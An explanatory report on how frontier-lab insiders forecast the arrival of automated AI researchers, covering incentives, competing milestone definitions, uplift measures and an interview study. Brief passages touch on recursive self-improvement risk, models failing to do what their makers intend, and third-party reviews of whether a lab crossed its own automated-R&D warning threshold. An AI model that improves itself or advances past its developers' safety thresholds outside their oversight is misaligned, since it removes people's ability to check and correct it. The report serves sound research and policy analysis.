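# Disagreement and forecast revisions among frontier-lab staff on automated AI researchers

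## Who the insiders are and how their forecasts are stated

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do the work of the people who build AI systems. A handful of companies are trying to make one, and many of their current and former employees have publicly said when they expect it. Their dates differ by years, and several have changed their dates more than once, both later and earlier.

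The date matters because a system that can do AI research could help build a better system, which could then do the research better still. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The companies now employ thousands. The loop could slow down because good ideas get harder to find, experiments need scarce chips, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues think the evidence points towards a large acceleration, but they call that evidence preliminary and mixed.

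### What frontier labs do

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) limits the term to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies sell access to their models, and they need that revenue and their investors' money to pay for the next ones. According to *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), making AI better at programming and AI research is increasingly a top priority for them.

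*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research roughly into choosing ideas, designing and coding experiments, running them, and analysing the results. For example, suppose a researcher at a lab suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at geometry. She has twenty other ideas, so she must decide whether this one deserves scarce computing time. If it does, she assembles the data, then writes and debugs the code for a test. Running the test may mean spreading it over many machines, watching for failures and sometimes stepping in. She must then work out whether any gain is real and whether it would survive in a much larger model.

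Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI R&D more finely, into over sixty tasks in six categories. It scores each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

These tasks take very different amounts of time. The researchers interviewed in Epoch AI's 2024 report, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, said that coming up with hypotheses is quick and implementing them is slow, and they considered both crucial. People in the field call skill at picking good experiments "research taste". An AI that writes all the code but has poor taste would save a lab a great deal of labour, but the lab would still depend on its best people. So an engineer who says that AI now does nearly all her work and a colleague who says that AI cannot do research may both be right about the same model.

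### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a current or former employee of a frontier lab. Insiders are worth hearing because labs use new systems internally before anyone else sees them, and because Chan and colleagues expect much of the data on whether AI research is speeding itself up to exist only inside the companies. Two of Chan's co-authors, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, are in a position to see such data.

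Nearly all current staff also have a financial stake in their lab, and in one case its size is public. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, calculated that Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion in shares when the company listed in November 2026, an average of roughly $44 million each. Most hold less than that. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million. Staff other than the founders could sell a tenth of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, so the value of more than half their stock still depends on the share price. It isn't obvious whether this favors earlier or later forecasts, because a near date for automated research may excite investors but may also alarm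 legislators.

Executives have the broadest view of a lab, including its unreleased models, computing budget, revenue and plans for the next few years, but they often learn the details of experiments second-hand. They also have the most to gain from a date that attracts capital and recruits, and the more sceptical researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that labs exaggerate for this reason. Anthropic's seven founders each hold about $20 billion in stock, although all have pledged to give away 80% of it. An executive's date may also be a company target rather than a prediction.

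Capabilities researchers, who work to make models more capable, see progress most closely. One former lab scientist told Field and colleagues that people inside remember what the models were like two and four years earlier, and the arguments then for why progress would stall, which "just turned out to be false". That is real evidence, but it comes from a selected group. Lab researchers in the same study said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs, so a shared expectation of rapid progress may be part of why they joined.

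The most sought-after of these researchers are freer to contradict their employers than their less famous colleagues are. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars and loose rules about posting on X.

Safety researchers study whether models do what their makers intend, and they see failures that may never reach the public. Their forecasts also call for some care, because a near date makes their work look more urgent. But speaking out can put their jobs at risk. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety teams. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information more than once and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according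 to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The public record doesn't settle which account is right. The three also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking out. If so, the silence of the remaining safety staff is weak evidence of what they believe.

Labs also employ product engineers, lawyers, salespeople and policy staff. They use the internal tools and hear the talk in the office, but most of them probably never look at experimental results. They own stock like everyone else, but lack a star researcher's bargaining power. They matter mainly when insiders are being counted. For example, over a thousand staff at top AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a slower pace, but the total doesn't show how many of them train models.

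Some former staff are the freest to speak, though this can cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, and according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, he refused to sign the departure agreement and gave up his equity. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that the agreement barred departing staff from criticising the company for life, and that those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI then said that it would not take anyone's equity for refusing. Other former employees keep their shares and so still have a financial stake in the company. The Anthropic listing made paper millionaires of former employees as well as current ones. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date, since someone who left in 2024 has not worked with the internal models of 2026.

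The label "insider" can also easily be applied too broadly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario of how AI might come to automate its own development, has five authors, but only Kokotajlo's biography there lists a job at a frontier lab.

### One forecast, several dates

Most careful forecasters spread their probability over many years rather than believing in a single date. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 spreads hers as follows (the numbers are invented).

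| Year in which automated AI research arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
| 2030 | 9% | 65% |
| 2031 | 7% | 72% |
| 2032 | 5% | 77% |
| 2033–2035 | 9% | 86% |
| 2036–2045 | 8% | 94% |
| Later, or never | 6% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027, to which she gives 20%. The median is the date by which she gives the event a 50% chance. Her probabilities add up to 44% by the end of 2028 and 56% by the end of 2029, so the median is around the middle of 2029. She could instead give a probability by a date, such as 28% by the end of 2027 or 65% by the end of 2030.

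The median is later than the mode because the distribution is skewed to the right. The event can't happen in the past, but it could be decades away. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also expects growth in both computing power and the number of human researchers to slow over time, which lengthens the tail by spreading the remaining probability over more years.

This forecast gives some support to both the headline "Expert: AI most likely to automate its own research in 2027" and the headline "AI won't match its makers until 2029, says expert". It also implies a 72% chance that AI won't automate its own research by the end of 2027, which could be a third headline. If a newspaper prints 2027 in the spring and 2029 in the autumn, its readers will see a two-year delay even though the forecast hasn't changed.

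Something similar happened to *AI 2027*. Its authors later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared that old mode with the output of a newer model at median settings. The authors' medians had moved later by then, though by less than such a comparison suggests, and they moved earlier again during 2026. Forecasters themselves can blur the distinction between mode and median. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had tried to write down what was most likely, and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

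A probability by a date is harder to misquote, but a single one doesn't determine the rest of the forecaster's distribution. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. The AI Futures Project later had to guess his 2018 median, and settled on "maybe" 2070.

Many dates also carry a condition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Dropping such a condition can change the date substantially. If the table above assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the forecaster sees a 30% chance of one long enough to push the event past 2031, her overall chance of seeing it by mid-2029 is 70% of 50%, or 35%. Her overall median moves to about the end of 2031, when the chance is 70% of 72%, or just over 50%. She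 could accurately answer "2029" or "2031", depending on whether she is asked what is technically possible or what will happen.

### When a date moves

Sometimes a forecaster revises a forecast because new evidence has changed their answer to much the same question. In 2022, Lifland moved his median for human-level AI from about 2060 to about 2050 because AI had done much better than he expected on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge.

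A forecast date can also move because the forecaster changes the method. The AI Futures Project used the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to forecast when coding would be fully automated. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up a lab's programmers and the other on how fast the leading lab's revenue is growing. The new dates were only slightly earlier, but the change in method could have moved them by years without any change in AI.

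Forecasters' own estimates can also differ from their models' outputs. Lifland's model for *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

In the same August post, the authors also said that their forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, although some authors had not been allowing for them. An August date may therefore not be directly comparable with an older one. Comparing dates for different milestones creates the same problem, since AI could take over a lab's coding well before it takes over the rest of the research.

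One announcement can contain all of these, as the August post did. In it, Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, after learning of a forthcoming evaluation. A reader who sees only the new date can't tell how much of the change came from the evidence.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think test scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so they could expect similar scores and still publish very different dates. That dispute is factual, though hard to settle. Insiders who contradict each other about automated AI research may also disagree about the facts, but they may only mean different things by "automated", or a lab employee may give a different date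 in public than she would give a friend.

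## What counts as an automated AI researcher

Labs and forecasters use at least nine milestones for automated AI research. Labs have probably passed the easiest, which only requires AI to contribute meaningfully to building new models. The hardest requires AI to outdo top human experts at virtually everything.

### The milestones side by side

Field and colleagues defined "AI systems for AI R&D automation" (ASARA) loosely for their interview participants, as systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". The acronym comes from Daniel Eth, who meant something much stricter, a system that could substitute for any remote R&D worker at a company advancing the state of the art. Field and colleagues used the looser definition to avoid steering participants towards one scenario, which is reasonable in an interview but makes the answers hard to compare with other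 forecasts. Most participants expected AI first to speed researchers up, then to handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally to run whole research cycles alone. AI that only speeds researchers up could satisfy the loose definition, while Eth's probably requires AI that can run close to the whole cycle alone.

The first of OpenAI's two milestones is a "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that by its own measurements it now has one. The second, its next target, is an "automated AI researcher" that can advance deep learning and alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) under human supervision. Press coverage has made this second system sound more independent. When chief executive Sam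 Altman announced the target on a livestream in October 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* described the goal as a fully autonomous researcher. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on the same livestream that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

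Anthropic wrote its milestones as triggers for stronger safeguards. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a single threshold for AI research. A model could cross it by fully automating the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" (roughly, the combined growth of computing power and of the efficiency with which a lab uses it). Anthropic later split these into two thresholds, which was sensible because a model could speed up a whole company without being able to do any one person's job.

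The AI Futures Project defines Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which the leading lab would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and Lifland and colleagues expect that it could automate all white-collar work.

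| Milestone | Who set it | What would show it was met | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASARA, loose | Field and colleagues | AI contributes meaningfully to building frontier models | Most lab researchers, though "meaningfully" has no cut-off |
| Research intern | OpenAI | AI finishes well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time | OpenAI, on its own tasks |
| Entry-level researcher | Anthropic | AI does all the work of a junior remote researcher | Anthropic, and any reviewers it admits |
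| Dramatic acceleration | Anthropic | Effective scaling speeds up sharply | Anthropic, and any reviewers it admits |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | The lab would give up its engineers before giving up AI for coding | The lab's leaders; outsiders only through estimates of coding speed |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | AI advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision | OpenAI, whose definition has no pass mark |
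| ASARA, strict | Eth | AI could replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company | Managers at the lab, one job at a time |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | The lab would choose AI alone over the world's best researchers without AI | The lab's leaders; outsiders only through the pace of progress |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Experts in each field, if they have access |

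The order from easiest to hardest is only approximate. A lab could reach AC before it can replace a junior researcher, even though AC sounds harder. An AI that writes code fast and in great quantity might be worth more to a lab than all its engineers, even if it fails at some tasks that any of them could do. To "fully automate" one junior job, though, it would have to manage every part of that job. A lab that reaches AC might also keep all its engineers, because people and AI together could still do better than AI alone.

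No lab will ever face the choices that define AC and SAR, so someone has to estimate whether an AI has reached them. Outsiders judging the other milestones also depend mostly on what a lab lets them see, and even a well-informed reviewer can be unsure whether a company has crossed a threshold it wrote itself. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risks were very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November about the August report, agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in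 July.

### Four measures of how much AI is doing

People often support claims about these milestones with a number, such as "90%" or "4x". The number usually comes from one of four measures, whose values can differ greatly for the same lab in the same month.

A lab can easily count the **share of code written by AI**. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that this share has no clear relationship to how much useful work gets done. At the time, Anthropic's staff reported that its model Claude made them 20–40% faster, although AI probably wrote most of the code they committed. Also, once AI writes 99% of the code, the share can hardly rise further, even if engineers go from being twice as productive to twenty times as productive.

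The **share of tasks delegated** is closer to what people care about, but it depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A lab that delegated more training-run checks and less inference code would report a higher success rate with the same model. Finishing 46% of tasks may also save much less than 46% of the staff's time, because someone has to check which tasks the agents got right.

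**Labour uplift** is how much more work staff get done with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, shows that "4x" could mean several things. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including thinking and meetings, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration. It could mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That last figure can be very high without much benefit. For example, an engineer might ask an AI for a chart that would have taken her two days to make by hand, but without AI she might never have made it.

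Forecasters also mix up these meanings. In an online discussion, Greenblatt forecast when AI would make up 90% of a lab's useful workforce, which he treated as equivalent to having the human employees run ten times faster. A commenter objected that the two didn't seem equivalent, and Greenblatt agreed that he meant the speedup. He also set a baseline, comparing staff with people who had only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. Without a baseline, an employee might compare today's tools with last year's and report a much smaller gain.

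When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it published a survey in which staff reported a productivity uplift of about 4x. Redwood Research estimated, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration was about 1.55x. Part of that gap may be real disagreement, but both figures could be correct, because staff could do their current tasks four times faster while the lab as a whole gains only 1.55x.

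**Progress acceleration** is how much faster models improve than they did in an earlier period, whatever the cause. It is the hardest of the four to measure and the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. But a lab can also speed up by buying more chips. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) argues that a lab with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them, and that AI's share falls below half once you count this.

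### Why AI can write most of the code while research speeds up only a little

Suppose a researcher spends 25% of her time coding, and AI makes the coding 10 times faster. In a 40-hour week she used to code for 10 hours. She now needs 1 hour for the same code, so she finishes the week's work in 31 hours. Her research has sped up by

1 / (0.75 + 0.025) = 1 / 0.775 ≈ 1.29.

If AI wrote all her code instantly, her overall speedup would still be only 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33. To double her speed, AI would also have to make the rest of her work about 1.6 times faster. So AI can write most of her code while her research gets only somewhat faster. Anthropic has described a similar pattern in its own work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. Anthropic considers its research significantly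 faster as a result, but doesn't yet believe it is twice as fast.

The calculation assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work. She might do better than 1.29x by switching to projects that need a lot of code, since code now takes less of her time. She might also do worse if she has to spend hours checking what the AI wrote.

Even a 1.29x speedup for every researcher would not make the lab's models improve 1.29 times faster, because the researchers still have to share the same chips. Redwood Research offers a rough formula for this:

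speed of AI R&D = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If AI makes everyone four times faster and the lab has no more chips, R&D goes about 2.15 times faster. Greenblatt attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to this kind of research. The other third comes from training models with more computing power, which faster staff don't directly affect. Overall progress therefore speeds up by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75x. The same formula gives these results for other levels of uplift:

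| Labour uplift | Speed of AI R&D | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.29x | 1.15x | 1.10x |
| 1.7x | 1.34x | 1.23x |
| 3.7x | 2.05x | 1.7x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |

This is why a 1.7x acceleration of progress is a much larger claim than a 1.7x labour uplift. A lab whose staff become 1.7 times as productive progresses only about 23% faster. To progress 1.7 times as fast through labour alone, it needs staff who are nearly four times as productive. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt thinks the one on labour could plausibly be as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3. With those values, a 1.7x acceleration needs an uplift of 2.8x or about 11x.

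Greenblatt's formula requires a 5.3x uplift to double the pace of progress, and he understands that the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8x. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40x if the 4x from its survey is the right starting point. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this and suspects that the survey mostly captures a general impression. Anthropic was using a doubling of progress as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A true 4x uplift would put the company close to that threshold on Greenblatt's formula, but still far from it on Anthropic's own estimate.

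### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

AC is about writing software. SAR also requires research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and interpret their results. OpenAI's intern needs little of it because people give it well-defined tasks. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Taste is valuable because chips are scarce. Imagine a lab that has enough chips to run ten large experiments a month, one of which usually leads to an improvement. If AI writes the code for all ten in an afternoon, the lab saves a lot of labour but still gets one improvement a month. If AI also chooses better experiments, so that two of the ten work out, the lab's progress doubles with the same chips. An AI with excellent taste would therefore relieve the shortage of computing power that limits progress in Greenblatt's formula. An AI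 that only codes can do much less about the shortage, although it could make some experiments run more efficiently.

People who agree about coding can still disagree by years about taste, partly because there is much less evidence about taste. Tests usually show within minutes whether a program works, but it may take weeks and an expensive training run to find out whether a research idea was good, and nobody learns what the rejected ideas would have achieved. Lifland and colleagues had to infer AI's taste. They kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and in the median run the AI of September 2026 already had the taste of a median researcher. A simple extrapolation from there gives SAR in 2027. Someone who thinks current AI is a fast but unimaginative assistant would reject that starting point, and could accept everything the forecasters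 believe about coding while giving a much later date for SAR.

Forecasters also disagree about how much automated coding would speed up the rest of AI R&D. In late 2025 Redwood Research sketched what would have to happen for Anthropic's public prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 to come true. In the sketch, AI fully automates research engineering in December 2026 and all of AI R&D by February 2027, because the automated engineers greatly speed up the remaining work. This is Redwood's reconstruction, and Anthropic may not accept it. Greenblatt's own median forecasts after the Mythos announcement put AC four years away and "AI R&D parity" (roughly, AI matching the human researchers) five years away. The two-month gap in the sketch and the one-year gap between Greenblatt's medians imply quite different views of how far good engineering can make up for poor research taste.

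### What remains when the definitions match

Some disagreements disappear once people say which milestone they mean. If one OpenAI employee says that automated research has arrived, meaning the intern, and a colleague expects it in 2030, meaning SAR, they may have the same forecasts for both milestones. Forecasts can differ by almost any amount when someone uses the loose version of ASARA, because it may describe tools that labs already use.

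Other disagreements remain even when the definitions are matched. Anthropic's description of "powerful AI" included intellectual abilities matching or exceeding a Nobel Prize winner's in most fields, which is hard to test. Redwood Research turned it into a more checkable definition, under which AI could fully or almost fully automate AI R&D, remote scientific work at most companies and labs in the relevant fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. After matching the definitions as well as it could, Redwood gave this a 6% chance by early 2027, whereas it read Anthropic's "we expect" as a probability of around 50%. Redwood made its estimate before the evidence from 2026 came in, but the gap shows that the two sides weren't just using words differently.

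The AI Futures Project provides a cleaner test, because its forecasters share a definition, a model and the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, gives median dates for AC of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These medians still span more than two years, about twice the gap between Greenblatt's dates for AC and AI R&D parity. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that among people who use strict definitions, forecast dates may depend less on the milestone than on who is forecasting.

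Such gaps can come from differences in inputs like Kokotajlo's. He estimated that AI made coding twice as fast in August, that the gain over 1x doubled every 5 months, and that AC corresponded to 20x. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the current speedup is only 1.5x, it takes 26 months. If the speedup is 2x but the gain doubles every 10 months, it takes about three and a half years. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a doubling time of about 2 months, or about 3.5 after correcting for Mythos Preview being unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose 5 partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

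These are disagreements about facts, and labs could measure some of those facts much better than they do. Redwood Research calls the current level of uplift "a particularly tractable empirical crux". If Greenblatt learned that Anthropic's serial labour acceleration was 4x, his median for AC would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. He also guesses that some people at Anthropic would move their medians later if they learned the acceleration was much lower than they expect.

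In November, after METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues all came to expect SAR in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They named the METR report as the biggest single reason. Their probabilities that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 still ranged from 35% to 65%. Their agreement on SAR depends on how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. If Tadepalli is right that AI explains less than half of it, the 1.7x figure is too high, and some of the old disagreement may return.

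## Interviews with 25 researchers at labs and universities

Most forecasts that give a date for automated AI research come from a few people who publish them. To hear from a wider group, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers anonymously in August and September 2025. Eleven of them worked or had worked at a frontier lab. The interviewers asked how AI might take over AI research, what could stand in the way and what could go wrong, but not when it might happen. The interviews are therefore useful mainly for understanding why researchers disagree.

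### The 25 participants

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 (about 14%) agreed to take part. Seven had written papers that the team found by searching for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from relevant workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine learning conferences. The remaining ten came through referrals and personal contacts, including contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The team asked early participants to recommend people who had thought hard about the subject or who might disagree with them.

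Of the 25 participants, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Selection could have inflated that number, because all three recruitment routes favour people who already find the subject interesting, and anyone who spends an hour discussing it probably takes it seriously. People who came through a safety programme may be unusually worried, but they can't account for the whole result. Even if all ten participants from referrals and contacts were among the 20, so were ten of the other 15. The views of the 157 people who didn't take part are much harder to guess.

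Not all of the 20 participants who ranked automated AI research among the worst risks expected a runaway loop. Sixteen of the 25 participants expressed some scepticism about explosive growth during their interviews, so at least 11 of the 20 must have done so. These views are consistent, because automated research could amplify other dangers without any explosion, and 18 participants worried that it would. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

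### Turning conversations into counts

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions, with room for follow-ups. One question was about how participants' own expectations compared with *AI 2027*. None called for a probability or a range of years, so nobody can calculate a median from the answers.

Severin Field, the first author, read the transcripts and sorted the participants' arguments into themes. He did this alone, so the study has no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed with him. The team used Anthropic's model Claude for the broader questions, such as whether a participant saw a clear path to automated research. Claude received one anonymised transcript at a time and sorted the participant's position into one of a few categories, including one for unclear answers.

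The paper's example prompt to Claude also included the type of organisation the participant worked for, which is a problem because one of the study's main findings is a difference between types of organisation. Claude could have read the same ambiguous answer as confident when it came from a lab researcher and as doubtful when it came from a professor. The team could easily repeat the exercise without the label, although many transcripts probably reveal where the speaker works.

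The choice of method or question may have affected how many participants were counted as expecting advanced AI to stay internal. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. In the main text, 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more complicated answers. Someone who expects a lab to keep its best model and sell a weaker version could reasonably be counted as expecting internal use or as giving a complicated answer.

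### Where labs and universities differed

Seventeen of the 25 participants expected roughly the same progression from coding help to full automation. Participants disagreed about whether incremental improvement would be enough to get there.

| Group | People | Roles | View of the path to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current lab staff | 7 | Research scientists | Mostly clear |
| Former lab staff | 4 | Research scientists | Mixed |
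| Academics | 9 | Three professors, one postdoctoral fellow, five PhD students | Spread out, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Other industry and non-profits | 5 | Two scientists at big technology companies, a start-up founder, a forecaster and a non-profit researcher | Mostly major obstacles |

In his 2026 follow-up essay, Field adds that 12 of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

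Much of the disagreement was about research taste. Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that research ideas have a "long tail", in which most are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the exceptional idea. A current lab researcher was more optimistic and thought the key threshold was whether a model could evaluate and rank its own answers, which models had only recently begun to do. The researcher argued that past that threshold, human time would no longer limit AI progress.

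The student thought that judging important new ideas requires something current models lack, while the lab researcher thought the necessary ability was already appearing. Ranking answers to a problem is easier to test than ranking research directions, so progress in ranking answers doesn't settle whether models can rank research directions.

Some participants didn't fit the pattern for their group. One professor imagined AI searching through an enormous number of training settings, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. The PhD student who made the long-tail argument expected AI to make pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training a model) significantly more efficient within one or two years. This is one of the few dates in the study, and it's an early one even though it came from a sceptic. Someone who sees no obstacle to automation could equally expect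 it to take 15 years.

The group differences also rest on very few people. If lab researchers as a whole were evenly split on whether the path is clear, a random sample of seven would still include five or more who thought it was about 23% of the time, and this sample wasn't random. But recruitment may have hidden part of the gap. Lab participants said they regularly discuss recursive self-improvement at work, whereas the same PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. Academics who agreed to an interview on the subject are therefore probably less typical of their profession than the lab staff are of theirs.

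Participants also said that their colleagues at similar institutions tended to think as they did. If that's right, the seven lab researchers may represent many others, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct, because people who see the same internal results and discuss them with each other don't reach their conclusions independently. Lab participants reported that their leaders encourage these discussions.

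Academics described pressure in the other direction. One PhD student said that raising such scenarios at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem uninformed. Participants familiar with research in China, Germany and the UK reported more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley, so location may explain some of the difference between labs and universities.

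The four former lab staff are too few to separate these explanations. If seeing rapid progress from the inside were enough to convince people, former staff should also mostly see a clear path, and they didn't. But some may have left because they already had doubts, and others may have missed the most convincing results.

### A lab researcher who expected no sharp threshold

Current lab staff imagined different kinds of change. One called "singularity" a good term because they couldn't see past the point at which a system improves itself very quickly. Another objected to the "all or nothing view" that self-improvement isn't happening today but somebody will one day get it working. This researcher expected the change to be "much more gradual" and compared automated research to an increase in the supply of labour.

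The gradualist took AI seriously, and thought that academics seemed less aware of what was coming than many politicians and members of the public. But a gradualist has no natural date to give for the arrival of automated AI research. They could give one for a particular milestone, such as Automated Coder, without expecting anything special to happen when a lab reached it. A third lab researcher warned against fixed regulatory thresholds partly because a lab might automate AI research and find it "not that big of a deal". These researchers could agree about next year's models and still disagree about how much the world would change afterwards.

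### Which milestones AI has reached since

In 22 of the interviews, participants discussed what evidence would change their minds or signal rapid acceleration. Field wrote in August 2026 that three developments had met some of the participants' milestones. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had matched top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sakana, an AI company, had built an "AI Scientist" that produced peer-reviewed workshop papers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had built an agent that repeatedly changes training code, trains a model, and decides whether to keep the change.

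The olympiad result is weak evidence that participants predicted anything, because Field and colleagues date OpenAI's gold medal to August 2025, the month the interviews began, and one participant was already citing the recent competition results. Karpathy's agent is more relevant, since it runs a small version of the research loop. It is similar to a suggestion from a non-profit researcher, who wanted to see an AI train a 7-billion-parameter model almost entirely by itself.

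Participants also often pointed to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. One current lab researcher assumed that the time horizon at 50% success would keep doubling every four months, in which case "you can put it on a calendar". The researcher thought that a 40-hour horizon might need another five doublings, which would take 20 months and end in spring 2027. This implies a starting horizon of 1.25 hours, and on that schedule models would reach 12 hours in September or October 2026. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours in early May, at least four months ahead of the researcher's calendar. According to Field, the trend is becoming harder to measure because it's difficult to assemble tasks that take people several days.

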